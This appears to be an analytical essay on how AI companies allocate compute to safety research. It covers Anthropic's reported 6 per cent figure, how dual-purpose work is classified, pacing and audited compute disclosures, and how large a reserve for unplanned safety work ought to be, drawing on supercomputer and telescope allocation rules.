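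One week is also a short sample. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute a week, with six for safety and 40 for one large training run. If the run stops for a week and its chips sit idle, safety's share rises to 10 per cent, although the safety teams still use six units. Anthropic's sample week also ended three days before the company began the review that uncovered its own security incidents, so the figure doesn't show how the later pauses and extra monitoring changed the split.

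Anthropic plans to publish these measures regularly, which would show any trend. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted in late October that the company had filed a share prospectus with the US securities regulator. Tom's Hardware found that the prospectus doesn't disclose how Anthropic allocates compute. Anthropic (2026) has also begun an annual Public Benefit Report, which assesses its progress towards five goals. One goal is to solve the technical problems of AI safety, so the report would be a natural place to repeat the measurement every year.

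So far, Anthropic is the only source for the 6 per cent figure. That may change, because it plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor metrics like this one, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

### Two mistakes in the press

Anthropic devoted an average of 6 per cent of its computing power for all AI R&D to safety, and 12 per cent of the computing power for the AI-driven part of that R&D. In the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that 6 to 12 per cent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. This wrongly presents the two figures as a range and as shares of all the company's computing resources. "Monitoring" is also misleading, because the figures cover alignment and interpretability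 research.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) got the 6 per cent right but wrongly reported that AI-driven work made up about 12 per cent of Anthropic's R&D compute. The 12 per cent is safety's share of AI-driven work, so it doesn't measure how much of the R&D compute went to AI-driven work.

Safety work used 6 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D compute overall and 12 per cent of the AI-driven part. Together, these figures limit how large the AI-driven part could have been. Suppose Anthropic used 100 units of compute, six of them for safety work. If 25 units were AI-driven, safety work used three of those and three of the other 75, or 4 per cent of the remainder. If 60 units were AI-driven, safety work would have used 7.2 of them, which is more than its total of six. Allowing for rounding, the AI-driven part therefore can't have been much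 more than half of the total.

The two percentages also show that Anthropic's safety work used agents more heavily than the rest of its research. In the example, three of the six safety units (50 per cent) were AI-driven, compared with 22 of the 94 other units (23 per cent). The first share would be about twice the second whatever the total number of AI-driven units.

One worry is that companies will assign their agents mostly to capability research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, can't show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. They propose that companies and third parties track this. Anthropic's figures are a start and mildly encouraging, but 88 per cent of the AI-driven compute went to work other than safety. A share of compute also doesn't show how much faster safety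 or capability research became.

### Moving the share without moving a chip

How a company classifies dual-purpose work can change its safety share more than any decision about chips. Let *S* be the compute for work that mainly serves safety, *D* the compute for work that serves safety and capability equally, and *T* the total R&D compute. The reported share is

(*S* + *wD*) / *T*,

where *w* is the fraction of dual-purpose work that the company counts as safety. Anthropic's rule sets *w* at zero. The table shows the share for a company with *S* = 6 and *T* = 100.

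| Dual-purpose work (*D*) | All counted as capability | Split equally | All counted as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 6% | 8.5% | 11% |
| 10 units | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| 20 units | 6% | 16% | 26% |

To its credit, Anthropic has the strictest rule of the three. But the 6 per cent figure is consistent with every row of the table, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic does a little dual-purpose work or a lot.

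The choice matters most when readers compare companies. A company whose work is 2 per cent safety and 10 per cent dual-purpose could count both as safety and report 12 per cent. It would look twice as committed to safety as Anthropic while doing a third as much work that is mainly about safety. Business Today reports that Anthropic wants other AI companies to publish comparable measurements, but acknowledges that no standard method exists.

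Even a strict rule requires someone to judge whether a project serves safety and capability equally. If a ten-unit project adds nothing to the safety share when the balance is judged to be 50–50, but adds all ten units when it is judged to be 51–49 in favour of safety, a tiny change in judgement raises the company's share from 6 to 16 per cent. The people making that judgement may also work for the teams whose projects they are classifying. Publishing *D* as a separate line would remove most of the difficulty, because readers could apply whichever rule they prefer.

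### Defining capability work

Some researchers want companies to limit the compute they use to make AI more capable, which would slow its development. They call this pacing. A limit needs a definition of what it restricts, and *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, November 2026) proposes one.

One proposal sets three conditions for defining capabilities activities. First, cutting the compute for these activities should substantially slow AI progress. Second, this should still hold if companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid the cut. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a project, even if they disagree about how much it would improve a model.

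Westover and Sheffield point out that counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three criteria. They reject this because they think companies should be able to use the rest of their compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their definition of capabilities activities therefore leaves out "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", although they would drop either exception if it proved too hard to judge.

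In doubtful cases, they would rather restrict harmless work than let capability research through. They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible, so its classification hardly matters.

Dean and Larsen, who published a scheme for limiting capability compute at the same time, make a similar distinction. They count compute as capability compute if the work improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. They admit that the term is hard to define precisely.

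Three invented projects show how far these ideas differ from Anthropic's rule. In the first, a company trains the model it is about to release to be more honest, which also improves the product. In the second, researchers record a large model's internal states to find out whether it recognises when it is being tested. In the third, a team trains an agent to be better at alignment research. Suppose R&D uses 100 units of compute in total, and only these three projects might count as safety work.

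| Project | Compute | Classified by main purpose, with ties going to capability | Classified as capability if it has any capability effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty training | 8 units | Capability | Capability |
| Study of internal states | 1 unit | Safety | Probably safety |
| Alignment research agent | 5 units | Safety | Capability |
| Safety share | | 6% | 1% |

The honesty training counts as capability in both columns if we assume that it serves the two purposes equally. The study of internal states might one day suggest a better way to train models, but it uses so little compute that Westover and Sheffield wouldn't worry about it. The research agent is hard to classify. The team wants it to automate safety studies, which is a good reason to build one, but an agent that designs and runs alignment experiments well could probably do the same for capability experiments. A limit that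 ignored the agent would fail the condition that cutting capabilities activities must slow progress.

The strict definition makes sense for a limit on capability research, but it is a poor measure of effort on safety, because a company could invest heavily in making its models honest and report almost nothing. It could also harm safety, because if honesty training counts towards the limit, it has to compete with capability experiments for a much smaller amount of compute.

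### From a log of jobs to an outside audit

Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish audited accounts of their compute, which they call Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. The process has four steps.

The company first logs every job in a database, with the GPU-hours and type of chip it used. A research job's entry also lists the job's owner, code and data. It links to the agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents the job started, because one agent can start many jobs that no person requested. An inference job's entry lists the model and whether the output is used for training.

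The company then converts GPU-hours on different chips into a common unit and uses both AI and people to sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. It also estimates how much compute was idle, including spare chips, downtime and new machines not yet in use. Without that estimate, the company could not account for all its chips, and nobody could tell an idle chip from one missing from the log.

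The company would then publish the overall split, perhaps every two weeks, along with its conversion ratios, its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 non-capability projects, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

Such a sample catches large errors more reliably than small ones. If a fraction *q* of the supposedly non-capability compute is really capability compute, the chance that a sample of 30 contains any of it is 1 − (1 − *q*)³⁰. That is 96 per cent if *q* is 10 per cent, but 45 per cent if *q* is 2 per cent. A reader would also have to recognise from the project's description that it was capability work.

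Finally, an independent auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements are punished. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers and move to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible. They expect this to make companies check their own disclosures, because a chief executive and a board would want to be very sure they weren't lying.

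Dean and Larsen invented two disclosures to show how a company could shift its compute. Their capability total includes both capability R&D and compute for customers whose results feed back into training.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability total | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers, without feeding into training | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
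| Non-capability R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Of the 46 percentage points of compute that leave capability work, 32 go to serving customers, seven to the classifiers and seven to non-capability R&D, which includes safety research. This split makes the plan easier for a company to accept, since it would earn revenue from most of the chips it moves. It also avoids giving safety teams far more compute than they could use.

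Safety research would still do very well under pacing. In the disclosure without pacing, non-capability R&D is about 6 per cent of all R&D, similar to safety's share at Anthropic. With pacing, its share is about 37 per cent, because non-capability R&D nearly triples and capability R&D shrinks sharply.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 per cent limit on capability compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress once AI systems can improve themselves) by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent disaster and would use it to put a more durable policy in place. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

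### How accurate an audit would have to be

A company could defeat the scheme by misclassifying capability work. Dean and Larsen say this can happen without deliberate deception, because people under a limit have a strong incentive to view their own work favourably. Staff could also mislead their leadership. Dean and Larsen don't consider the basic version robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to evade it.

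That accuracy would be enough to check a limit on capability compute but not to check a safety share. If the error means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports 20 per cent for capability work might use 26 per cent, which is still far below 66 per cent. But if it reports 11 per cent for non-capability R&D, the true share could be as low as 5 per cent. Without pacing, the 4 per cent in the example is smaller than the possible error. To confirm a small safety share, an auditor would have to examine the safety projects themselves, not just subtract everything else from the total.

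Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues with medium confidence that nearly every restriction on AI research depends on such disclosures, because a company could otherwise break the restriction on chips that nobody monitors. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are more doubtful that the benefits of pacing AI development would outweigh its drawbacks. But they too want more transparency and better verification tools now, so that companies could move resources away from the riskiest research if automated R&D passed a danger threshold.

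Rules that limit R&D compute as a whole would avoid the argument over what counts as safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies could be required to spend all their compute on inference during a temporary pause. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on total R&D compute. Under either rule, an auditor would only need to distinguish research from serving customers, which is much easier than judging the purpose of each experiment.

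A cap on total R&D compute is simpler to audit because the auditor doesn't have to define safety work, but it could also reduce safety research. If a cap cut a company's R&D from 68 per cent of its compute to 30 per cent, and safety kept 6 per cent of R&D, safety's share of all compute would fall from about 4 per cent to less than 2. A requirement to spend all compute on inference might leave none for safety experiments. A total cap would therefore work better with a minimum for safety, but the auditor would then have to define safety work.

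### A third of the budget

The best-known proposal for such a minimum is much higher than any share a company has reported. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which they published in *Science* in 2024, repeated the call. They wanted safety funding comparable to funding for capabilities, and cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety.

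There is a good economic reason for safety to get a higher share than companies choose to give it. A company bears the full cost of its safety research, but much of the benefit goes to people outside it, who would share the harm if something went wrong. Companies are therefore likely to do too little. This argument supports raising the share but doesn't show how far to raise it. A third is a round number that conveys a priority, and nobody has calculated that the last dollar would do more good at 33 per cent than at 20 or 50.

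The proposal covers whole budgets, including salaries, so Anthropic's 6 per cent isn't directly comparable. Counting salaries probably doesn't close much of the gap. Suppose compute makes up 80 per cent of a company's research budget and staff the other 20 per cent. If safety gets 6 per cent of the compute and 16 per cent of the staff, it gets 8 per cent of the budget. Even if all the staff worked on safety, its share would reach only about 25 per cent unless the company also moved compute to safety.

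A company could close the gap to one third more easily by changing what it counts as safety work. If it used 6 per cent of its computing power for safety and 28 per cent for dual-purpose work, it could count all of it and claim to have met the target. Including "ethical use" widens the category further. Under Dean and Larsen's strict rule, the company would have to change its research a great deal to reach a third, as in their example with pacing.

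Critics of a minimum share object that it measures how much compute safety work uses, not whether AI becomes safer. Google DeepMind's team used a lot of compute on sparse autoencoders before learning that a probe that needed little compute worked better for its task. A share can even fall because research is going well. If a safety team finds a way to run the same experiments with half the compute, and nothing else changes, its share drops from 6 to about 3 per cent. A company with a mandatory minimum might then run unnecessary experiments to meet it.

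Safety results are harder to audit than compute use. There is no agreed measure of how safe a model is, some results take years to appear, and a company that sets its own goals can set easy ones. An auditor can already check GPU-hours against a log. A minimum share therefore gives a safety team some protection while its research is still uncertain, when it has the least evidence to help it compete for compute.

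Inputs are also a poor measure of capability research. In November, OpenAI proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers this much better than compute alone because companies keep learning to do more with the same chips. If the compute a company needed for the same progress fell by two-thirds each year, efficiency gains would take about 13 months to offset a cut in capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of compute. It would probably take longer, because the cut would also slow the experiments that produce those gains.

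Measures of results can mislead too. According to OpenAI's figures, perplexity barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't measure.

The best approach is probably to publish compute use and results together. Anthropic already has a list of safety goals and a way to measure compute. If it reported how much compute each goal had used, readers could tell whether a lack of compute might explain a missed goal.

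### Counting publications

Publications can be used as a measure instead of compute because anyone can count them without the company's help. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 232 posts across seven teams, assuming no post appeared under more than one. The share of those posts on safety depends on which teams count as safety teams.

| Teams counted as safety | Posts | Share |
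|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 50 | 22% |
| Alignment and interpretability | 85 | 37% |
| Alignment, interpretability and Frontier Red Team | 124 | 53% |
| Those three and Societal Impacts | 154 | 66% |

The Frontier Red Team tests what models can do, so the 53 per cent of posts cover roughly the same kinds of work as Anthropic's 6 per cent of compute. The posts span several years and the compute figure is for only one week, but that can hardly explain a ninefold difference.

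Secrecy probably explains much of it. Companies rarely publish methods that make models more capable, because those are valuable to competitors, but they have good reasons to share safety findings. None of the seven teams is for training more capable models, although most of the research compute presumably goes to that. Suppose 16 per cent of a company's research projects are about safety. If it publishes 80 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the others, safety makes up 75 per cent of its publications. If it then publishes only 2.5 per cent of the others, the share rises to 86 per cent, although the research hasn't changed.

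A count also gives a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project that used thousands of chips. It can miss work, since some of Anthropic's alignment research appears only on a separate blog. Comparing companies is harder still because each has its own standard for what to post, and Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its commercial models.

Unlike a compute share, publications show what the research found, and other companies can use the findings. Changes in one company's publication list may also be informative, as long as its publishing habits stay the same. If Anthropic's interpretability team published half as much for a year, outsiders would have reason to ask whether it had lost compute, moved to work it couldn't share, or taken on longer projects.

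## How much to hold back for work nobody planned

After a company decides how much compute its safety teams get, it still has to decide how much of that to assign in advance. If it assigns everything, a researcher who sees a model behave oddly in the third week of a quarter has to wait for the next planning round. Holding back too much leaves planned projects short of compute while the reserved chips may sit unused. Economists and mathematicians have studied similar problems for decades, and some public institutions that share out scarce machines publish their rules.

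### Why to try an option that looks worse

Anyone who chooses repeatedly between uncertain options faces the explore–exploit problem of when to stay with the one that has worked best and when to try another. Suppose a safety team has a method for finding flaws in models that produces results worth 10 a quarter. A new method has a 20 per cent chance of being worth 20 a quarter and an 80 per cent chance of only 5, and the team would need one quarter to find out which. The new method's expected value in that quarter is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8, so a manager who looks only one quarter ahead will always reject it.

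Over ten quarters, the old method produces 100. Suppose the team instead tries the new one for a quarter and then keeps whichever is better. It can expect 8 in the first quarter and 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12 in each of the other nine, or 116 in total. On average, the trial lowers output by 2 in the first quarter and raises it by 2 in every later quarter, because the team then knows which method is better. The trial raises expected total output if the team can use the result for at least two more quarters. A team that must justify each project by what it will produce before the next review would never run the trial.

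Mathematicians have devised rules for such choices. One common rule scores each option by

average result + √(2 ln *t* / *n*),

where results lie between 0 and 1, *t* is the number of trials so far and *n* is the number of trials of that option. It then picks the option with the highest score. After 100 trials, a method that averaged 0.6 over 90 of them scores 0.92, while one that averaged 0.4 over the other ten scores 1.36, so the rule tries the apparently worse method again. The bonus for uncertainty shrinks with each trial, and a method that really is worse soon gets few chances.

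To do well whatever the options' true success rates are, a strategy must never stop testing the weaker ones, but the number of those tests only has to grow with the logarithm of the total number of trials. If the first 100 trials include ten of a doubtful option, the first 10,000 need to include only about 20. This assumes that the success rates never change. A safety method that failed on last year's models may work on this year's, so a company has reason to keep exploring at a steadier rate.

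These rules also assume that someone can list the options. A company can reserve computing power for trials of uncertain methods it already knows about. But it could not have listed emergent misalignment before Betley's team found it by accident. The only way to provide for discoveries like that is to keep some chips uncommitted.

### A rule for the size of the reserve

A company deciding how much compute to hold back has much the same problem as a newspaper seller deciding each morning how many papers to stock. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, but stocking too few loses sales. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, and its solution gives a size for the reserve.

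Let a unit of compute be worth *p* in planned work, *o* in an unplanned opportunity and *s* if the company reserves it and no opportunity arrives, with *s* < *p* < *o*. Let *R* be the reserve and *D* the amount that unplanned opportunities turn out to need. Now suppose the company considers adding one more unit to the reserve. If *D* is greater than *R*, the extra unit goes to an opportunity and is worth *o*. Otherwise it is worth *s*. Its expected value is therefore

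P(*D* > *R*) × *o* + [1 − P(*D* > *R*)] × *s*.

Adding the unit makes sense while this is more than *p*, which means while

P(*D* > *R*) > (*p* − *s*) / (*o* − *s*).

The company should stop when the two sides are equal, or at the last step before the inequality fails.

For example, a company might have a safety budget of 100 units a quarter. Opportunities need 5 units each and arrive independently, at an average of two a quarter, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. Planned work is worth 1 per unit and an opportunity is worth 3. If unused chips are worthless, the threshold is (1 − 0) / (3 − 0), or 33 per cent. If the company can recover 0.8 per unit by using the chips for something else in the meantime, the threshold is (1 − 0.8) / (3 − 0.8), or 9 per cent.

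| Reserve | Chance of needing the last 5 units | Total value if *s* = 0 | Total value if *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 86% | 108.0 | 108.5 |
| 10 | 59% | 111.9 | 114.0 |
| 15 | 32% | 111.7 | 116.6 |
| 20 | 14% | 108.9 | 117.2 |
| 25 | 5% | 104.7 | 116.8 |

If unused chips are worth nothing, the best reserve is 10 units, because the next five would have only a 32 per cent chance of being useful. If unused chips recover 0.8, the best reserve is 20 units. The totals are based on the assumption that the company misses any opportunity the reserve can't cover. If managers could interrupt planned work with little loss, they could hold back less.

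Small mistakes in the size of the reserve make little difference. With *s* = 0, a reserve of 15 units is almost as good as one of 10. Holding nothing back is much worse in both cases.

In experiments, people facing such decisions tend to choose a stock too close to average demand and then adjust it towards the most recent demand. Average demand here is 10 units, so a manager with that habit would hold about half the best reserve when unused chips are worth 0.8. The manager might also cut the reserve after a quarter without opportunities, although 14 per cent of quarters would have none by chance.

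### Lending the reserve to preemptible jobs

A company can get some value from reserved chips by running preemptible jobs on them until someone needs the chips. Such a job saves its state at regular intervals and restarts from the last saved state after a stop. If it saves every 30 minutes, each stop wastes 15 minutes of work on average, and restarting might take another 15. With one stop every ten hours, the job would lose about 5 per cent of its time.

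A value of 0.8 therefore seems attainable, though it would depend mostly on which jobs can stop at any moment, and those are often not urgent.

In the example, lending out a 10-unit reserve raises the total value from 111.9 to 114.0. Lending also makes a larger reserve worthwhile, and that larger reserve brings the total to 117.2. If preemptible jobs were worth as much as planned ones, the threshold would drop to zero, and the company could keep its whole budget flexible without losing anything.

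This calculation assumes that managers always release the chips when an opportunity arrives. If they do so with probability *r*, and the chips otherwise keep producing a value of *s*, the threshold becomes (*p* − *s*) / [*r*(*o* − *s*)]. When managers release the chips half the time, the best reserve falls from 20 units to 15 with lending, and from 10 to 5 without it. OpenAI's executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for flex compute, so even a large pool would have been a poor reserve for that team.

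### What a company can measure and what it must guess

Only the ratios between the three values matter, so a company can set *p* at 1 without estimating the absolute value of its planned research. The comparison should use the least valuable project on the plan, because that is the one a reserve displaces. That project is probably worth much less than the average one.

The company can estimate *s* from its own records by comparing how much useful work preemptible and ordinary jobs finish per GPU-hour. It can estimate demand by logging every unplanned request and its size, including the ones managers refuse. The log will understate demand if researchers have stopped asking because they expect a refusal. An error in the demand estimate matters a lot because, without lending, the best reserve is 5 units if opportunities arrive once a quarter on average and 25 units if they arrive four times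 a quarter.

The estimate must also include urgent work. Suppose urgent jobs of 5 units each arrive once a quarter on average and always take priority. They would use up a 10-unit pool in 26 per cent of quarters, leaving nothing for exploratory research. A company that wants chips for both therefore needs a larger pool or two separate ones.

The value of an opportunity, *o*, is mostly a guess. A few discoveries probably account for most of the benefit. If one opportunity in 50 is worth 150 per unit and the other 49 are worth nothing, the average is 3, as in the example. But a company that tried 20 opportunities would have a 67 per cent chance of finding nothing. If it then estimated *o* from its own records, it would get zero and would seem to have reason to abolish the reserve.

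Fortunately, the best reserve changes less than *o* does:

| Value of an opportunity (*o*) | Best reserve if *s* = 0 | Best reserve if *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 10 | 20 | 25 |

If a company lends its reserve well but can't tell whether *o* is 3 or 10, it is choosing between holding back 20 and 25 units. Lending therefore helps even when it recovers little extra work, because a bad guess about *o* does less harm.

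Better records also wouldn't make the company count the benefits of safety research to outsiders. If a discovery is worth 5 per unit to society but only 1.5 to the company, then without lending, the company would hold back 5 units when 15 would be best for society.

### How US supercomputer centres divide their time

The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs two of the world's most powerful supercomputers for open science, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne. Up to 60 per cent of their computing time goes to the INCITE programme, 30 per cent to the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) and 10 per cent to the directors of the two centres, according to *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026). insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) gives the ALCC share as 10 to 30 per cent of each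 machine.

INCITE is a competitive programme for large projects. New proposals for 2027 were due on 15 June 2026, seven and a half months before projects start on 1 February 2027. Someone who had an idea on 16 June would have to wait until early 2028 to start, if the next round follows the same timetable. Applicants must also explain how each planned set of runs will help them reach their milestones. Yet INCITE (2024) describes its mission as "high-risk, high-payoff science", so DOE gives most of its planned time to research that may fail.

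The directors' 10 per cent is available all year, and the centres' managers review requests for strategic impact and feasibility. The time goes to the centres' priorities and to start-up work, in which researchers adapt their software to the machine and measure how well it runs. INCITE strongly encourages future applicants to do this start-up work, and can refer a promising project that isn't ready for a full award to a small preliminary one. Argonne's centre, ALCF, was already setting aside 10 per cent for such projects in 2013, with awards typically lasting three to six months.

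Start-up time like this would help exploratory safety researchers get their first evidence when projects are ranked centrally. But it is mostly used to prepare for the next planned round, so a researcher with a surprising result would have to compete for this time with people testing their software.

The reserve leaves less computing time for other users. Berrill and colleagues report that INCITE's reviewers considered 88 per cent of the 2026 proposals worthy of support, but only 46 per cent of the new ones got time. INCITE awarded 37 million node-hours on Frontier (a node is one of its 9,856 computers, each with four graphics processors). If that was 60 per cent of the time, the directors' 10 per cent was about 6 million, enough for seven more projects of average size. The last planned project to get time on Frontier is therefore still a good one, so *p* is high and the formula gives a smaller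 reserve.

INCITE also protects some researchers who might lose in an open ranking. It commits 10 per cent of its allocatable time to people who are within ten years of their PhD and have never led an INCITE project. Their proposals go through the same peer review as the others, but the managers then consider the good ones separately. In 2026 this group got 16 per cent of the time, which suggests that many of its proposals could compete without help. An AI company could likewise rank exploratory safety proposals separately and reserve a minimum share of computing power for those that pass review.

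ALCC has a new rule for taking back unused time, which DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* sets out for the year that began in July 2026:

| Date | Share of allocation used | Share of the unused balance removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2026 | Less than 10% | 25% |
| 1 November 2026 | 10% to 25% | 15% |
| 1 March 2027 | Less than 25% | 50% |
| 1 March 2027 | 25% to 50% | 25% |

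A project with 700,000 node-hours that had used only 35,000 by November would lose about 166,000. Its leader gets a reminder two weeks before each date and can ask in writing for an exemption. Both sides know in advance how many node-hours a project will lose for a slow start, which is an advantage over having a manager decide each case privately. Exploratory projects would need the exemption more than most, since a team may spend months on small tests before it knows what to run at scale. Such teams might also waste node-hours to stay above the threshold.

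### Discretionary time on the Webb telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope also has a reserve of up to 10 per cent, but for almost the opposite purpose. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs the telescope's science operations, accepts requests at any time of year for truly unexpected events and urgent new observations, according to its *James Webb Space Telescope Director's Discretionary Time*. In pre-launch planning slides, Reid (2016) put the maximum at 877 hours per yearly cycle, enough for 58 requests of 15 hours each.

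STScI's *JWST Cycle 5 Director's Discretionary (DD) Time Proposals* sets the rules for requesting this time on the Webb telescope from July 2026 to June 2027. A time-critical request, typically for less than 15 hours, must be for work that astronomers could not have proposed in an earlier round and that can't wait for the next one. A "Discovery" request, typically for less than 10 hours, must promise to speed up an important discovery. STScI first checks whether the request is urgent and follows the rules. It then looks for four outside reviewers, who don't know who made the request. They grade the request from 1 to 5 on scientific merit, importance to astronomy in general and urgency, and say whether only Webb could do the work.

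The review usually takes about three weeks, though STScI can do it in as little as five days. Observations normally start more than two weeks after the review. In rare cases, they can start within two to three days, but this greatly disrupts the schedule.

STScI has had to keep ordinary requests out of this reserve. *JWST Cycle 4 Director's Discretionary (DD) Time Proposals* explains that during the previous cycle STScI stopped accepting small pilot studies as Discovery requests and added its own urgency check. It also refuses requests that merely prepare for a later round, which the supercomputer centres encourage. A company that wanted both start-up studies and quick responses to discoveries would do better with two pools, because the steady demand for pilots could easily use up a shared one.

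Approving a request in three weeks is fast for a telescope with yearly planning rounds, but it may not be for an AI company. If OpenAI reviews its projects every one to two months, an idea that arrives at a random time waits two to four weeks on average for the next review, so a three-week approval for unplanned work would save little or no time. A reserve for unplanned work is useful only if researchers can get compute from it much sooner than through the ordinary process, perhaps within a few days for small requests.

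The urgency test would also need changing. An exploding star fades, but researchers can study the same model again next quarter if the company keeps a copy. By that standard, most odd findings about models could wait. But in the meantime, the company may train and release another model with the same flaw. It would be better to judge urgency by which decisions the result could change and when the company will make them.

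### Funding that tolerates failure

Reserving chips for exploratory research does little if researchers lose them after the first disappointing result. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examined how funding terms affect scientists by comparing two groups of similarly accomplished biomedical researchers. One group was supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US charity that tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives researchers a lot of freedom to change direction. The other had grants from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research. Those grants had shorter review cycles and deliverables set in advance.

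The charity didn't choose its researchers at random, so a simple comparison would partly have measured its skill at spotting talent. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to comparison scientists who resembled the charity's researchers and looked at how each group's output changed over time. The charity's researchers produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison scientists, and their work moved in new directions more often.

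This is some of the best evidence that patient funding encourages exploration, but the charity may have recognised promise that doesn't appear in a publication record, and no weighting can correct for that. Its support also combined tolerance for failure with money, prestige and freedom, so the study can't separate their effects. Citations are also an imperfect measure of good science, and a poor one for safety research that a company keeps secret.

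The study is more relevant to how long a compute allocation should last than to how large the reserve should be. A researcher who expects to lose her compute at the next review has little reason to start an experiment that needs several quarters to produce useful results. A company could guarantee a few exploratory researchers a modest amount of compute for a year or two and judge them at the end on everything they learned, including what didn't work.

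### Where the comparison with companies breaks down

The public institutions mostly cap the share of computing power reserved for unplanned research. A rule of "up to 10 per cent" limits what a director can take from planned research but doesn't guarantee that unplanned research gets anything. A cap makes sense where the planned users are outsiders who need protection from the people running the machine. In an AI company, the people running the machine also have products to launch, so the unplanned safety work needs the protection. A company would therefore need a minimum enforced by someone other than the product managers.

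Independent review is also harder for a company than for INCITE, which used 109 peer reviewers from around the world for its 2026 round. An AI company can't send details of an unreleased model to its competitors' researchers, and its own experts often want the same chips. It could ask staff from other safety teams to review requests, but in a small department the reviewers would soon know whose idea they were reading, and might later need that person to approve a request of their own.

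Product deadlines can also suddenly change the value of planned work. If a late release doubled *p* from 1 to 2, the best reserve in the example with lending would fall from 20 units to 10. A company following the formula would then cut the reserve just when exploratory researchers had no other source of computing power. A company can avoid this by fixing the safety budget first and using the formula only to divide it. A surge in customer demand then wouldn't affect *p*, though a late round of safety tests still would.

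AI companies' plans also go out of date much faster. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, a company's computing power would double in the seven and a half months between INCITE's application deadline and the start of its projects. A fixed number of GPU-hours would then be about half as large a share of the company's computing power as when the researcher applied. The model she wanted to study might also have been replaced.

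A company that plans more often needs a smaller reserve, because less unexpected work comes up between planning rounds. But managers can also use each round to take chips from a project that has no results yet, so frequent planning suits exploratory research only if researchers keep their own allocations for several rounds.
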